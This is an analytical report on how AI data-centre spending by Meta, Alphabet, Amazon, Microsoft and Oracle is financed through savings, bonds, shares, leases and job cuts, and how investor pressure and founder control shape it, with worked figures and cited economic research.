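Earlier results suggest that investors do not object to AI spending as such. In July, Amazon raised its capex plan by $20 billion and its shares rose 15.3%, while Microsoft's shares had their best day in 18 years (NTB's *Apple stupte mens Amazon klatret på Wall Street*). Meta's shares lost nearly 8% in the same week. In October 2025, Alphabet's shares had also risen even though it planned to spend more than expected (Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rises on Sales Beat Fueled by Google Cloud Unit Growth* (2025)), while Meta's had fallen after it warned of much higher costs (Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025)).

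Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could point to growing cloud sales on those occasions, while Meta does not have a large cloud business. Investors seem to accept more spending when they can see revenue from it. But there are only a handful of cases, and strong results elsewhere in these companies could explain some of the pattern.

### How a lower share price reaches managers

A fall in the share price affects managers partly by reducing the value of their pay, though it takes no cash from the company. Large technology companies pay executives mostly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after they have stayed for some years. An executive with $40 million of unvested Alphabet shares would have lost about $5 million on October 29.

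There is good evidence that this pressure affects investment. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that American companies increased research spending more slowly in years when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest. The vesting dates came from grants made years earlier, so they are unlikely to reflect the quality of the company's projects at the time. The finding also implies that the sooner executives' shares vest, the more reason they have to avoid a bad quarter rather than invest for the future.

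Ordinary employees receive shares too. If the share price drops by 12.6%, a company needs 14% more shares to give a new engineer the same $200,000 in stock. It can issue the extra shares, which reduces every existing shareholder's portion of the company, or make up the difference in cash, which it may be short of.

After such a fall in its share price, a company must also sell 14% more new shares to raise $20 billion. This hardly matters to a company that pays for its investments from its own cash. Microsoft's Amy Hood expects free cash flow to remain positive in the financial year to June 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Meta could also go for some time without outside money, because it has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But S&P Global expects the six largest builders' free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027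 and to recover only by 2029, 王 reports. The longer they depend on new shares or loans, the more investors' opinions will matter.

Shareholders can also campaign openly. An activist investor buys a stake, publishes its demands and, if managers refuse, asks other shareholders to replace some of the directors. Even a small stake can be enough, because the activist can win with other shareholders' votes. Managers often concede something before a vote, so the number of contested elections understates activists' influence.

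### Why founder control weakens the pressure

An activist can't win a vote against someone who holds most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta with only about 14% of the shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founder owns 14. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and each of the other 86 carries one, the founder has

(14 × 10) ÷ (14 × 10 + 86) = 140 ÷ 226 = 62% of the votes

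The founder can therefore choose the directors, who hire the chief executive and approve the budget. A rival can't buy the company without the founder's consent, even when the share price is low.

Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use for investment, acquisitions and staff pay. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) describes the aim as raising cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control. If the company in the example issued 20 new shares with one vote each, the founder's voting power would fall from 62% to 57%, whereas issuing 20 non-voting shares would keep it at 62%. Either way, the founder's claim on profits would drop from 14% to 11.7%.

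The example also shows that Meta could raise a lot of money without the new class of non-voting shares. The founder would keep a majority of the votes until the company had issued 54 new voting shares, more than half as many as it started with. Non-voting shares give Zuckerberg more room to sell or donate shares, and protect his control if Meta pays for acquisitions and staff with new shares for many years.

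Founder control mainly protects Zuckerberg from being dismissed. He still faces other pressures, but he can decide for himself how much they matter. He owns so many shares that a 7% fall in Meta's share price costs him well over $10 billion on paper. Meta also has to pay its engineers competitively, and investors who have no say in how it is run may offer less for new shares.

Investor pressure mattered a great deal at Meta in 2022. Its revenue was shrinking, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day that October after it forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. The investment firm Altimeter Capital had just published an open letter asking it to cut staff costs by 20% and capex by at least $5 billion a year. Altimeter couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, but Meta announced job cuts within two weeks, lowered its capex forecast to $30–33 billion by February, and spent about $28 billion. Meta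 also switched to a cheaper data centre design, so investor pressure doesn't explain the whole reduction. Still, the case shows that even a founder with a majority of the votes may give way when the business is weak and its share price falls sharply. In October 2026, when Meta's revenue was growing 26%, a 7% fall in its share price was much easier to ignore.

### Whether the pressure reduced AI spending

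Fitzgerald's figures show that the builders' capex forecasts for 2026 mostly rose over the year and then held steady. If investors had forced the builders to spend less on AI, those forecasts should have fallen.

| Capex forecast for 2026 | Change from January to July | Change from July to October | What the company said about later spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +$20bn | None | "Meaningfully more" in 2027 |
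| Alphabet | +$20bn | None | A significant increase in 2027 |
| Meta | +$15bn at the bottom of the range, +$10bn at the top | +$5bn at the bottom | Gave no figure for 2027 |
| Microsoft | About +$35bn, from Fitzgerald's estimate | −$5bn | Over $50bn in the last quarter of 2026 |

Hood attributed Microsoft's reduction, which looks like an exception, to late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the roughly $50 billion it had planned. That shortfall is about as large as the cut in the yearly forecast, so Microsoft seems to have left its fourth-quarter plan unchanged, which supports Hood's explanation. Microsoft would also be unlikely to let its quarterly spending rise above $50 billion if it were cutting back.

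Meta offers the most direct test because investors punished it repeatedly. Its shares fell in October 2025 after the warning about 2026 costs, but Meta then raised its 2026 capex forecast between January and July. The shares fell again in July after quarterly free cash flow dropped 91% (Fortune, 2026), and Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range again in October.

Founder control doesn't seem to be the reason spending held up, since spending forecasts also rose at Amazon and Microsoft, which give each share one vote. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half of that company's votes. Between January and October, the midpoint of the forecast range rose by 12% at Meta, 11% at Alphabet and 10% at Amazon. Microsoft's forecast rose by about 21%, although its starting figure is only an estimate. Four companies are too few to detect a modest effect of founder control.

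This evidence is limited because the companies might have planned to spend even more if share prices had been higher. A shortage of chips or electricity could also keep spending below what managers want, so that investors' complaints would not reduce it further. It is too early to see any effect of October's share prices, because large orders for 2026 were already in place. The companies' figures for 2027 will provide the first proper test. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts, "We can fund this plan," and showed no sign of yielding to investors.

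Investor pressure may have led to cuts outside AI. Meta said it would move money from its loss-making virtual reality business to AI, Gerut reports. Such a shift lets a company respond to complaints about cash without cutting the AI spending that caused them, and it would not appear in any capex forecast.

### What research says about short-termism

Short-termism is the idea that investors make managers sacrifice a company's future for the next quarter's results, and economists have argued about it for decades. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 American finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this gave up a little value. To make earnings smoother from one quarter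 to the next, 78% said they would give up some value.

These answers concern hypothetical choices, and the questions about lost value mostly involved small amounts, so they don't show how much damage the pressure does. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, tried to estimate it. He compared firms that had just met analysts' profit forecasts with firms that had just missed them. The two groups should be very similar, but research spending had grown more slowly at the firms that just met the forecast, which suggests that some of them had cut it to meet the target. In Terry's model of an economy where managers face this temptation, the pressure lowers growth by at most about 0.1 percentage points a year. A reduction of that size would leave output about 5% lower after 50 years.

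The evidence against widespread short-termism comes mainly from long-run results. Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have complained about short-termism since around 1980. If they had been right, companies would have run out of good investments and profits would have fallen by the time he wrote, but American corporate profits were near record highs. This is a reasonable objection to the claim of severe damage, but it is less convincing against a small effect like Terry's, which other causes of high profits could easily hide.

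Studies disagree on whether listed companies invest less than private ones, which have no share price to worry about. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) found that private American firms invested more and responded more strongly to new opportunities. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) found from tax returns that listed firms invested more, mainly because they did more research. A firm's choice to list its shares depends partly on its investment plans, so neither study can fully isolate the effect of shareholders.

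Most of this research is about earnings targets, and cutting a server order does little to help meet them because depreciation spreads the cost of servers over several years. A manager who needs more profit this quarter will look for cuts in wages, advertising and research before data centres. The survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal is therefore compatible with record AI spending, and it suggests that earnings pressure would lead companies to cut other budgets. When investors press for free cash flow instead, a dollar saved on servers counts as much as a dollar saved on anything else.

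### The case for asking for proof

It is hard to call investors short-sighted given how much spending they have already funded. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' capex since they began reporting it now exceeds $2 trillion, and shareholders have let most of the cash they could have received go into data centres. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology infrastructure spending of $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, nearly triple the $404 billion spent in 2025. Given that growth, it is a modest request for investors to want clarity, as Otto says they still do, about how Meta's share of the spending will become a return for them.

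Pressure from shareholders can also limit wasteful spending. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with plenty of spare cash tend to spend it on growth even when the projects are poor, because they enjoy running a larger company and the money isn't theirs. In *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?* (2018), Brav, Jiang and colleagues found that companies targeted by activist funds later spent less on research but obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Activists choose their targets, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. Still, the result suggests that a cut in investment isn't always a loss.

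Investors' caution could help the companies building data centres as a group. In the earlier example of two cloud companies, building alongside a rival lost $263 million and staying out lost $300 million, so both built. If more expensive funding added $50 million to the cost of building, building alongside a rival would lose $313 million, more than staying out, and only one data centre would go up. Higher funding costs would be harmful if demand were strong enough to fill both.

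What investors can reasonably ask of a company depends on how long its investment should take to pay off. Amazon would have to stop building to make its free cash flow positive next quarter. But as long as companies building AI infrastructure don't disclose utilisation and revenue per chip, investors have to judge multi-year projects by quarterly cash flow. This secrecy probably causes some of the sharp swings in share prices.

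## Where the money for AI spending comes from

The largest builders of AI spend more cash than they bring in, and investors have not stopped them. Cutting jobs or other budgets is one of several ways to cover the gap. Firms that use AI need far less money and can often pay for it out of their ordinary budgets, so they mostly have to choose which budget to shrink.

### What has to add up

A company's payments and receipts have to balance every year, which gives a simple equation:

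Capex = operating cash flow + new debt and equity − dividends and buybacks − increase in cash held

New debt is what the company borrows minus what it repays, and new equity is what it receives for new shares. In a buyback, the company buys its own shares from shareholders. If the company draws on its savings, the last term is negative, which leaves more for capex. Lower wages and higher prices raise operating cash flow, so they have no separate terms.

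Oracle relies more on outside money than the other large builders. In its financial year to May 2026, its capex of $55.7 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $32.0 billion by $23.7 billion. The cash-flow statement in Oracle (2026) shows how it funded the difference.

| Oracle, year to May 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 32.0 |
| New debt, minus repayments | +40.2 |
| New shares | +6.4 |
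| Sales of investments and other items | +3.6 |
| Dividends | −5.8 |
| Buybacks, including shares withheld for staff taxes | −0.2 |
| Increase in cash held | −20.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 |

Oracle raised $46.6 billion from lenders and shareholders, almost twice the gap, and saved much of the rest. It could have paid for that year's capex without cutting anything. But the equation holds by definition, so it can't show why a company chose one source over another. Oracle also made large job cuts that year, which the bank TD Cowen expects to free $8–10 billion of cash a year, according to The Next Web. Without those cuts, Oracle would have to borrow more or keep less in reserve.

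The coming year looks manageable too. MarketBeat reports that Oracle plans about $70 billion of capex in the year to May 2027, after subtracting customers' advance payments and short-term financing from suppliers. It spent $47.7 billion on the same basis the year before. Dividends and debt that falls due add about $13 billion, and Oracle expects to raise about $40 billion from investors. That leaves roughly $43 billion to cover from operations and existing cash. If operations bring in no more than last year's $27.4 billion, which excludes advance payments, Oracle would use up half of its $31.3 billion in cash. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Oracle reported operating cash flow of $23 billion in the first quarter alone.

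Analysts expect other builders' capex to rise by more than their operating cash flow. In a July 2026 analysis for Reuters, Murugaboopathy and Dogra used analysts' forecasts for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Between 2025 and 2027, the five companies' combined yearly operating cash flow was forecast to rise by $340 billion and their capex by $534 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for each extra $1 of operating cash flow.

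That ratio compares the increases in capex and operating cash flow, not their totals. A company with operating cash flow of $100 billion and capex of $60 billion has $40 billion left over. If operating cash flow doubles to $200 billion and capex grows at that ratio, capex reaches $217 billion and the company is $17 billion short. So a business can grow very fast and still go from paying for its own investment to needing outside money.

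The July forecasts may already be too low. Analysts had raised their estimate of the five companies' 2026 capex by half since January, from about $485 billion to $730 billion. The forecasts implied that yearly free cash flow would fall by $194 billion by 2027, but it had already fallen by $147 billion at the four companies in Fitzgerald's count in the year to September 2026.

### Savings and bonds

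Savings are the simplest source, because a company can spend them without anyone else's agreement. Meta has just over $82 billion in reserve. Phillips sees no sign that this is getting dangerously low, but it is small relative to the company's spending plans. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by September, so its 2026 forecast implies another $49–59 billion in the last quarter. If operating cash flow stays at the third quarter's $32.8 billion, the shortfall is $16–26 billion, and the savings would last three to five quarters at that rate. Holiday advertising should reduce the shortfall in the last quarter, but not in the quarters after it.

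Most builders borrow well before their savings run out, mainly by selling bonds, which are tradable loans that companies often call notes. According to Rijo, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock around the time of its $9.1 billion shortfall in the third quarter. Like Oracle, it raised far more than it needed to cover its shortfall. A company that expects to need money for years has good reason to borrow while lenders are willing.

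Companies must repay bonds, with interest, from later cash flow. Oracle's annual report (Oracle, 2026) lists $43.0 billion of notes sold during the year, nearly all at fixed rates between 4.45% and 6.85%. The interest comes to about $2.4 billion a year, or 7–8% of last year's operating cash flow. Oracle doesn't have to repay $18 billion of the notes until 2045 or later. By then it will have replaced today's chips several times, paying for each replacement while still paying interest on the original debt.

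Lenders also seem to have become more demanding. Oracle pays 5.95% on its notes due in September 2055 but 6.70% on those due in February 2056. Part of the difference may reflect a general rise in interest rates.

Borrowing therefore delays the decision about whether to make cuts. If the data centres earn more than the interest and the cost of replacing the equipment, Oracle can repay the debt from the profits without making cuts. If they earn less, Oracle has to pay lenders with money from the rest of the business, and the resulting cuts may come years later, when people no longer connect them with AI.

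### New shares and smaller buybacks

A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but the new owners get part of all future profits. Oracle raised $5.0 billion in February from preferred shares, which pay a 6.5% dividend and later turn into ordinary shares. It also arranged to sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares gradually at the market price, but had sold none by the end of May.

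Selling shares is most expensive for the companies that need the money most, because investors' doubts lower their share prices. Oracle's shares had lost 36% of their value in 2026 by late July, as Murugaboopathy and Dogra noted. At that price, the company would need to sell 56% more shares to raise $20 billion than at the start of the year.

Cancelling a buyback has nearly the same effect as selling new shares. A company that drops a planned $10 billion buyback keeps $10 billion in cash, and the shares it would have bought stay with investors. Cancelling a buyback is easier, however, because the company doesn't have to find buyers or announce a sale.

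Oracle spent $95 million on buybacks in the year to May 2026, down from $600 million. The reduction saved $505 million, about 2% of the $23.7 billion gap, and left little buyback spending to cut. Dividend payments rose by 22% to $5.8 billion. Oracle pays staff partly in shares, and with few buybacks to offset the new ones, the average number of ordinary shares grew by 2.5% in a year.

Firms commonly prefer to cut buybacks before dividends. Brav, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Payout Policy in the 21st Century*, surveyed 384 finance executives and found that many would sell assets, borrow or pass up good investments before reducing the dividend. They buy back shares mostly with what is left after investment. Buybacks are therefore a natural first source of money for AI, and cutting them takes nothing from employees or other projects.

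In July, Murugaboopathy and Dogra reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had covered dividends and buybacks from free cash flow in their latest financial years, but thought buybacks could be at risk. But Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so any payouts they made that quarter came from savings or outside money. A company gains little by selling shares and buying them back at the same time, so large buybacks at Alphabet are hard to justify for now.

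### Customers, partners and landlords

A builder can also have its customers pay for the equipment. Oracle's large AI contracts now include $75 billion of hardware that customers either pay for in advance or buy themselves and hand to Oracle to run. That is more than Oracle's capital spending for the year to May 2026. Oracle still provides the building, power and network, but it has to raise much less money.

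Advance payments from customers can temporarily raise a company's cash flow. Oracle's operating cash flow rose by 54% in that year, but would have risen by 32% without the $4.6 billion it received in advance payments. Oracle still has to deliver the computing, and won't be paid again when it does. If the customer is an AI developer that loses money, it has to raise the money from its own investors.

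In a joint venture, outside investors pay for most of a building and the technology company rents it. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion. The company will contribute about $8 billion and its partners about $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

The partners want their money back with a return. Suppose, for illustration, that they require 8% a year and recover everything through equal payments over 20 years. Meta would then have to pay about $3.3 billion a year for their share, or $67 billion in total. Meta avoids $33 billion of spending now in exchange for decades of payments.

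An ordinary lease works the same way without the ownership stake. Oracle's balance sheet at the end of May included $29.7 billion of operating leases, up from $13.1 billion a year earlier. Once a lease begins, the company has to show both the right to use the building and the debt to the landlord on its balance sheet. Before that, a signed lease appears only in the notes to the accounts. A company can therefore commit to decades of rent on a site that is still under construction without changing its reported debt.

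### Why commitments make later cuts more likely

Alphabet has made the largest commitments of this kind recorded in this report. Its executives told investors in October that it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that haven't started. The total is $1.08 trillion, with payments extending past 2031, according to Rijo. That equals more than six years of Alphabet's operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate.

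The total overstates what Alphabet has promised to spend on data centres, because it also covers things like video rights and electricity that Alphabet would have bought anyway. Much of the spending will also earn revenue. But Alphabet has to pay even if that revenue is lower than expected, which affects what budgets it can cut in a bad year.

Two hypothetical companies each have $100 billion a year to spend. One has committed $30 billion of it in advance and the other $80 billion. A recession then cuts each company's available cash by $10 billion.

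| $ billion | Few commitments | Many commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cash available in a normal year | 100 | 100 |
| Payments already promised | 30 | 80 |
| Left for budgets the company can change | 70 | 20 |
| Left after cash falls by $10 billion | 60 | 10 |
| Cut in those budgets | 14% | 50% |

Both companies lose the same amount, but the second has to take it from a much smaller set of budgets, which would include wages, marketing, research and payouts to shareholders. It can't easily cut the AI spending it has promised, even though that might be the least profitable item after a fall in demand.

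The company could avoid such deep cuts by borrowing, selling surplus capacity or negotiating a delay. All three get harder if weak demand for AI is the cause, since lenders would be nervous and rivals would have surplus capacity too. Contracts also differ in how binding they are, and Oracle says it can still adjust the timing of some of its capital spending. If demand stays strong, the commitments need not lead to cuts, and they give the company equipment that its rivals may struggle to get.

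### How firms that use AI pay for it

A company can also pay for AI by raising its prices, without borrowing or turning to shareholders. There is little direct evidence that companies have done this specifically to pay for AI, though software suppliers may have. In a February release on company budgets, Gartner (2026) named the rising cost of subscription software, along with AI itself, among the reasons IT budgets were growing. If suppliers pass on the cost of AI, their customers have to cover it.

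A typical small firm can easily fund its AI spending, since the median AI budget in the CFO survey was less than a tenth of a percent of the median firm's revenue. Larger firms have to make choices about funding. In August 2026, Gartner asked 150 finance executives at organisations with at least $250 million of revenue how they would pay for AI. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) lists their answers.

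| Source of money for AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| New budget that adds to total spending | 46% |
| Savings on staff or consultants | 25% |
| Money from non-IT budgets, such as marketing or operations | 23% |
| Cuts to other software | 15% |
| Savings from AI already in use | 4% |

The answers add up to 113%, so some executives named more than one source. If everyone named at least one, at most 13% did so, and most firms rely mainly on a single source.

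*Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026), which repeats much of Gartner's announcement, reports the survey's most quoted number, that 54% plan to fund their 2027 increase in AI spending by reducing overhead staff and costs. Overhead here means selling, general and administrative expenses, which cover departments such as sales, finance and human resources. The 54% figure seems hard to reconcile with the 25% who named staff or consultants.

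The 54% may be everyone who named at least one source other than new budget. That would fit the numbers, because the 54% and the 46% with new budget add up to exactly 100%. The other four answers total 67%, which is 13 points more than 54%, and the overlap in the whole table is also 13 points. On this reading, the 54% would include firms that cancel some software subscriptions without cutting staff. Gartner may instead have asked a separate question, in which case the match is a coincidence. Either way, the 54% covers cost reductions in general and doesn't mean that more than half of firms plan to dismiss people to pay for AI.

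With only 150 respondents, each of the larger percentages could easily be off by seven or eight points. The percentages are also shares of firms rather than of dollars, so a company that gets 5% of its AI money by shrinking a consulting contract counts the same as one that gets all of it from redundancies.

The 4% figure is low but fits the earlier evidence that AI's gains rarely show up in company accounts. Some of the staff savings may also come from AI, in which case 4% understates how far AI already pays for itself. Gartner analyst Nauman Abbasi warned that many finance chiefs demand payback within 12 months. Gartner also says companies risk losing knowledge if they cut staff before the new systems work properly.

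Paying for AI by cutting other spending can also distort the return a firm calculates. Suppose a firm ends a $1 million consulting contract, spends the money on AI, and credits the AI with saving $1 million. If the firm could have done without the consultants anyway, the saving isn't a benefit of the AI, and the true return may be negative.

### Which budgets shrink

Department budgets give some idea of where the money comes from. A Gartner survey of more than 300 finance leaders, released in February, found that 75% planned to raise technology budgets in 2026 and 48% planned to raise them by at least 10%. Average growth in human resources budgets fell from 2.4% to 0.7%, which is probably a cut after inflation. Gartner attributes this to reduced hiring and efficiency gains from AI, so the slower growth may be a result of using AI as well as a way to pay for it.

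An earlier release, Gartner (2025), listed where finance chiefs were looking for overhead savings for 2026. Human resources came first at 57%, then corporate IT at 53%, ahead of legal at 40% and marketing at 27%. Many firms therefore seem to look for savings in the department that buys much of the AI, for example by retiring old systems, even while its total budget grows.

AI is taking a larger share of marketing budgets that have hardly changed. Gartner (2026) surveyed marketing chiefs and found that their budgets rose only from 7.7% to 7.8% of company revenue, and that 15.3% of that money goes to AI. AI spending is therefore 1.2% of revenue, which leaves 6.6% for everything else. If marketing departments had spent nothing on AI in 2025, their other spending would have fallen by 14% relative to revenue, but they did spend something, so the actual reduction is smaller. Some of the AI money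 also pays for better versions of tools they already used.

Cuts that coincide with AI spending may have another cause. Gartner (2025) reported in July that 37% of finance leaders had paused some capital spending while AI remained a top priority. In the same release, it cited interest rates, inflation and trade policy as sources of uncertainty. Many of their firms might have paused projects even if they had bought no AI.

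### Competition for money inside a company

Economists have better evidence on whether a shortage of cash in one part of a company causes cuts in another. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied 40 non-oil divisions of 26 American oil companies after the oil price fell by about half in 1986. These divisions didn't depend on expensive oil, so the fall gave them no reason to invest less. Yet they cut their investment compared with other firms in their industries, most likely because their parent companies had less cash to share.

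This is strong evidence that money for unrelated projects comes from a common pool, even in large companies that can borrow. It doesn't prove that the cuts did harm, because the divisions that cut most had been receiving money from the rest of the company in 1985, and some may have been getting too much.

AI strains the pool of cash because one project needs more of it, even though cash is still coming in. Lamont's result is most relevant to a company that has committed to AI spending and then sees its main business weaken. Alphabet would be in that position if its search advertising shrank while it still had to pay for chips and leases.

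Moving money between divisions can also be the right decision. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) models a company that can't raise enough money for all its good projects. Its head office can move cash from one division to another, which a bank lending to separate firms can't do. Stein calls this "winner-picking".

Suppose a company can raise only $100 million and is considering two projects that each cost that much. An AI project would bring in cash worth $130 million today, and a new warehouse would bring in $115 million. The company should choose the AI project and gain $30 million, even though the warehouse would also be profitable. If it could raise $200 million, it should build both and gain $45 million. The limit on its funds therefore costs the company $15 million in missed gains, and choosing the warehouse instead would raise that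 to $30 million.

The head office has to know which project is worth the most. In Stein's model, it judges this best when it oversees a few similar projects that it can compare. An AI assistant and a warehouse are hard to compare, particularly when the forecast for the assistant assumes that every saved hour turns into money. If the AI project is really worth $105 million, the company has given up $10 million by choosing it. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) add in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that managers who lobby the head office can get more money for their divisions than their projects justify. Enthusiasm for AI probably makes such lobbying easier.

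Researchers could adapt Lamont's test to the present boom by comparing, for example, investment in Amazon's warehouses with investment by retailers that build no data centres, before and after Amazon's AI spending took off. If Amazon's warehouse investment fell behind the other retailers' while demand for deliveries stayed strong, AI spending would be a likely cause. Department budgets and surveys are much worse at showing whether AI spending caused a cut, because they don't include a comparison with similar firms that spent little on AI.

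## Whether AI spending causes job cuts

Wages are one of the largest expenses a company can cut to pay for AI. Several big technology companies cut thousands of jobs in 2026 while spending record amounts on AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. AI spending caused a job cut only if the company would have kept the job had it spent less on AI.

### Four explanations for a cut

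A company may cut jobs to pay for AI, because AI already does the work, because managers expect it soon will, or for unrelated reasons while blaming AI. The spending itself causes the cuts only in the first case. If AI does the work, a cheap tool could eliminate as many jobs as an expensive one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The cuts pay for AI | The company is short of cash or profit, and the cuts include jobs that AI can't do |
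| AI does the work | The affected teams already use AI and produce as much as before with fewer people |
| Managers expect AI to do the work | The cuts come before anyone has measured a saving, and some employers have to rehire |
| Other reasons, blamed on AI | Rivals that spend little on AI make similar cuts, or the company had hired too many people |

A job-cut announcement can have more than one explanation, and its timing doesn't always show which ones apply. If a company cuts jobs before an AI tool arrives, its managers may expect the tool to do the work, or they may need the money to buy it. Later events are often more informative. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision because it still needed the staff.

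### The cuts at Meta

Meta has explained its reasons for job cuts more openly than most companies. In March, Reuters reported that the company was considering laying off about 20% of its staff. Tech Brew's *The never-ending year of efficiency* attributed the plan to the cost of AI infrastructure and an expectation that AI tools would let smaller teams do more.

The actual cut was smaller. On April 23, Meta told employees that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and cancel 6,000 vacancies (Ruwitch, 2026). Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, wrote in the memo to employees that the cuts would "allow us to offset the other investments we're making" (Business Today, 2026).

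A week later, Mark Zuckerberg told staff that computing infrastructure and people were Meta's "two major cost centres" and that investing more in one left less capital for the other. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) reports that he also said the use of AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs".

Zuckerberg had a reason to say this even if it was only partly true, since employees are less likely to use AI tools they think will replace them. He has also claimed that output per engineer has risen 30% since early 2025. If so, the same work would need 23% fewer engineers. But investors would probably have preferred to hear that AI was making staff unnecessary, so his statement is still fairly good evidence that money was a motive.

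Meta carried out the layoffs in May, reportedly dismissing 8,000 employees. It also moved about 7,000 others to new groups that build AI tools and apps, and said it expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees*.

### What 14,000 positions can pay for

If a position at Meta costs an average of $400,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, cutting the 14,000 positions would save $5.6 billion a year. That is 4% of $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's capital spending forecast for 2026. The day before Zuckerberg spoke to staff, Meta raised both ends of that forecast by $10 billion, nearly twice the yearly saving.

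The saving is larger in comparison with depreciation. Suppose 65% of the $140 billion goes on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 25 years. In billions of dollars, the capex then adds

Yearly depreciation = 91 ÷ 6 + 49 ÷ 25 ≈ 17

Cutting the 14,000 positions would offset about a third of this. The cost per position is an assumption, so the table shows how the result changes with it.

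| Assumed cost per position | Yearly saving | Share of capex | Share of added depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $3.5bn | 2.5% | 20% |
| $400,000 | $5.6bn | 4% | 33% |
| $600,000 | $8.4bn | 6% | 49% |

At any of these costs, the cuts barely help Meta pay for its data centres, but they can protect its margin. A saving of $5.6 billion a year is $1.4 billion a quarter, or about 2.2% of Meta's third-quarter revenue. Excluding its legal charge, Meta's operating margin that quarter was about 35%. It might have been about 33% if Meta had kept and filled all 14,000 positions.

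Paying staff in shares widens the difference between cash and profit. A share grant reduces profit just as a salary does, but the company doesn't pay it in cash. If shares make up 40% of the $400,000, the cuts raise yearly profit by $5.6 billion but cash flow by only about $3.4 billion.

Meta also told investors in January, and again in July, that its operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the jump in capex. Cutting wages helps to meet a profit target like this, while cutting capex does little in the first year.

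Meta was not short of cash when it announced the cuts. It had $81.2 billion of cash and securities at the end of March and paid $1.35 billion in dividends that quarter, an annual rate of $5.4 billion (Meta, 2026). Suspending the dividend would have saved at least about as much cash as eliminating the 14,000 positions, but it would not have raised profit, because a dividend isn't an expense. Meta's choice is therefore better explained by a wish to protect profit than by a shortage of cash, although companies also hesitate to cut dividends because shareholders dislike it.

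Zuckerberg's argument that more money for computing leaves less for people depends on the total being fixed. Meta can get more cash from lenders and partners, but profit is a tighter limit because every extra dollar of wages or depreciation reduces it.

Meta can't protect its margin for long by cutting jobs. Another year of capex at the same level would add another $17 billion to yearly depreciation. Meta would have to cut 14,000 more positions every year to keep offsetting a third of the increase, and it had only about 78,000 employees before the layoffs. Cancelling the 6,000 vacancies kept costs from rising but did not lower them, since nobody held those jobs.

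### How other companies compare

Tech Brew and The Next Web report that other companies gave different reasons for cutting jobs. The table's savings for Amazon and Microsoft assume $400,000 per position, the same figure used for Meta. Oracle's saving of $8–10 billion a year is TD Cowen's estimate.

| Company | Positions cut in early 2026 | Reported reason | Yearly saving as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
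| Meta | 14,000, including vacancies | To offset other investments | 4% |
| Amazon | About 16,000 | To reduce layers and bureaucracy | 3% |
| Microsoft | About 9,000 | To free up cash | 2% |
| Oracle | Up to 30,000 | To fund AI infrastructure | 14–18% |
| Atlassian | About 1,600 | To fund AI and sales to large customers | Not a large builder |
| Block | About 4,000 | AI | Not a large builder |

The figure for Microsoft is The Next Web's combined count of 23,000 reductions at Meta and Microsoft, minus Meta's share. Microsoft offered employees money to leave voluntarily, so fewer may have left. It had the least financial need to cut, because its free cash flow of $18.6 billion in the third quarter was about five times what 9,000 positions would cost in a year. Fortune (2026) notes that Microsoft and Meta had made several rounds of layoffs in recent years, so some of these jobs might have been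 cut even without the AI boom.

Amazon could have kept the 16,000 jobs it cut. They would have added about $6.4 billion to a yearly cash outflow of $42.4 billion, which the company already had to cover from savings and outside money. Chief executive Andy Jassy said of an earlier round of cuts, in October 2025, that the reason was the company's culture and not finances or AI, at least for the time being. That may be true, but a company that expects much higher depreciation also has more reason to look for management layers to remove.

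Oracle is the most likely example of a company cutting jobs to pay for AI. TD Cowen's estimate of the savings from the cuts equals 34–42% of the gap between Oracle's capital spending and its operating cash flow in the year to May. Oracle had raised enough outside money to cover that year's gap without the cuts, so the savings matter more for how much it has to borrow later.

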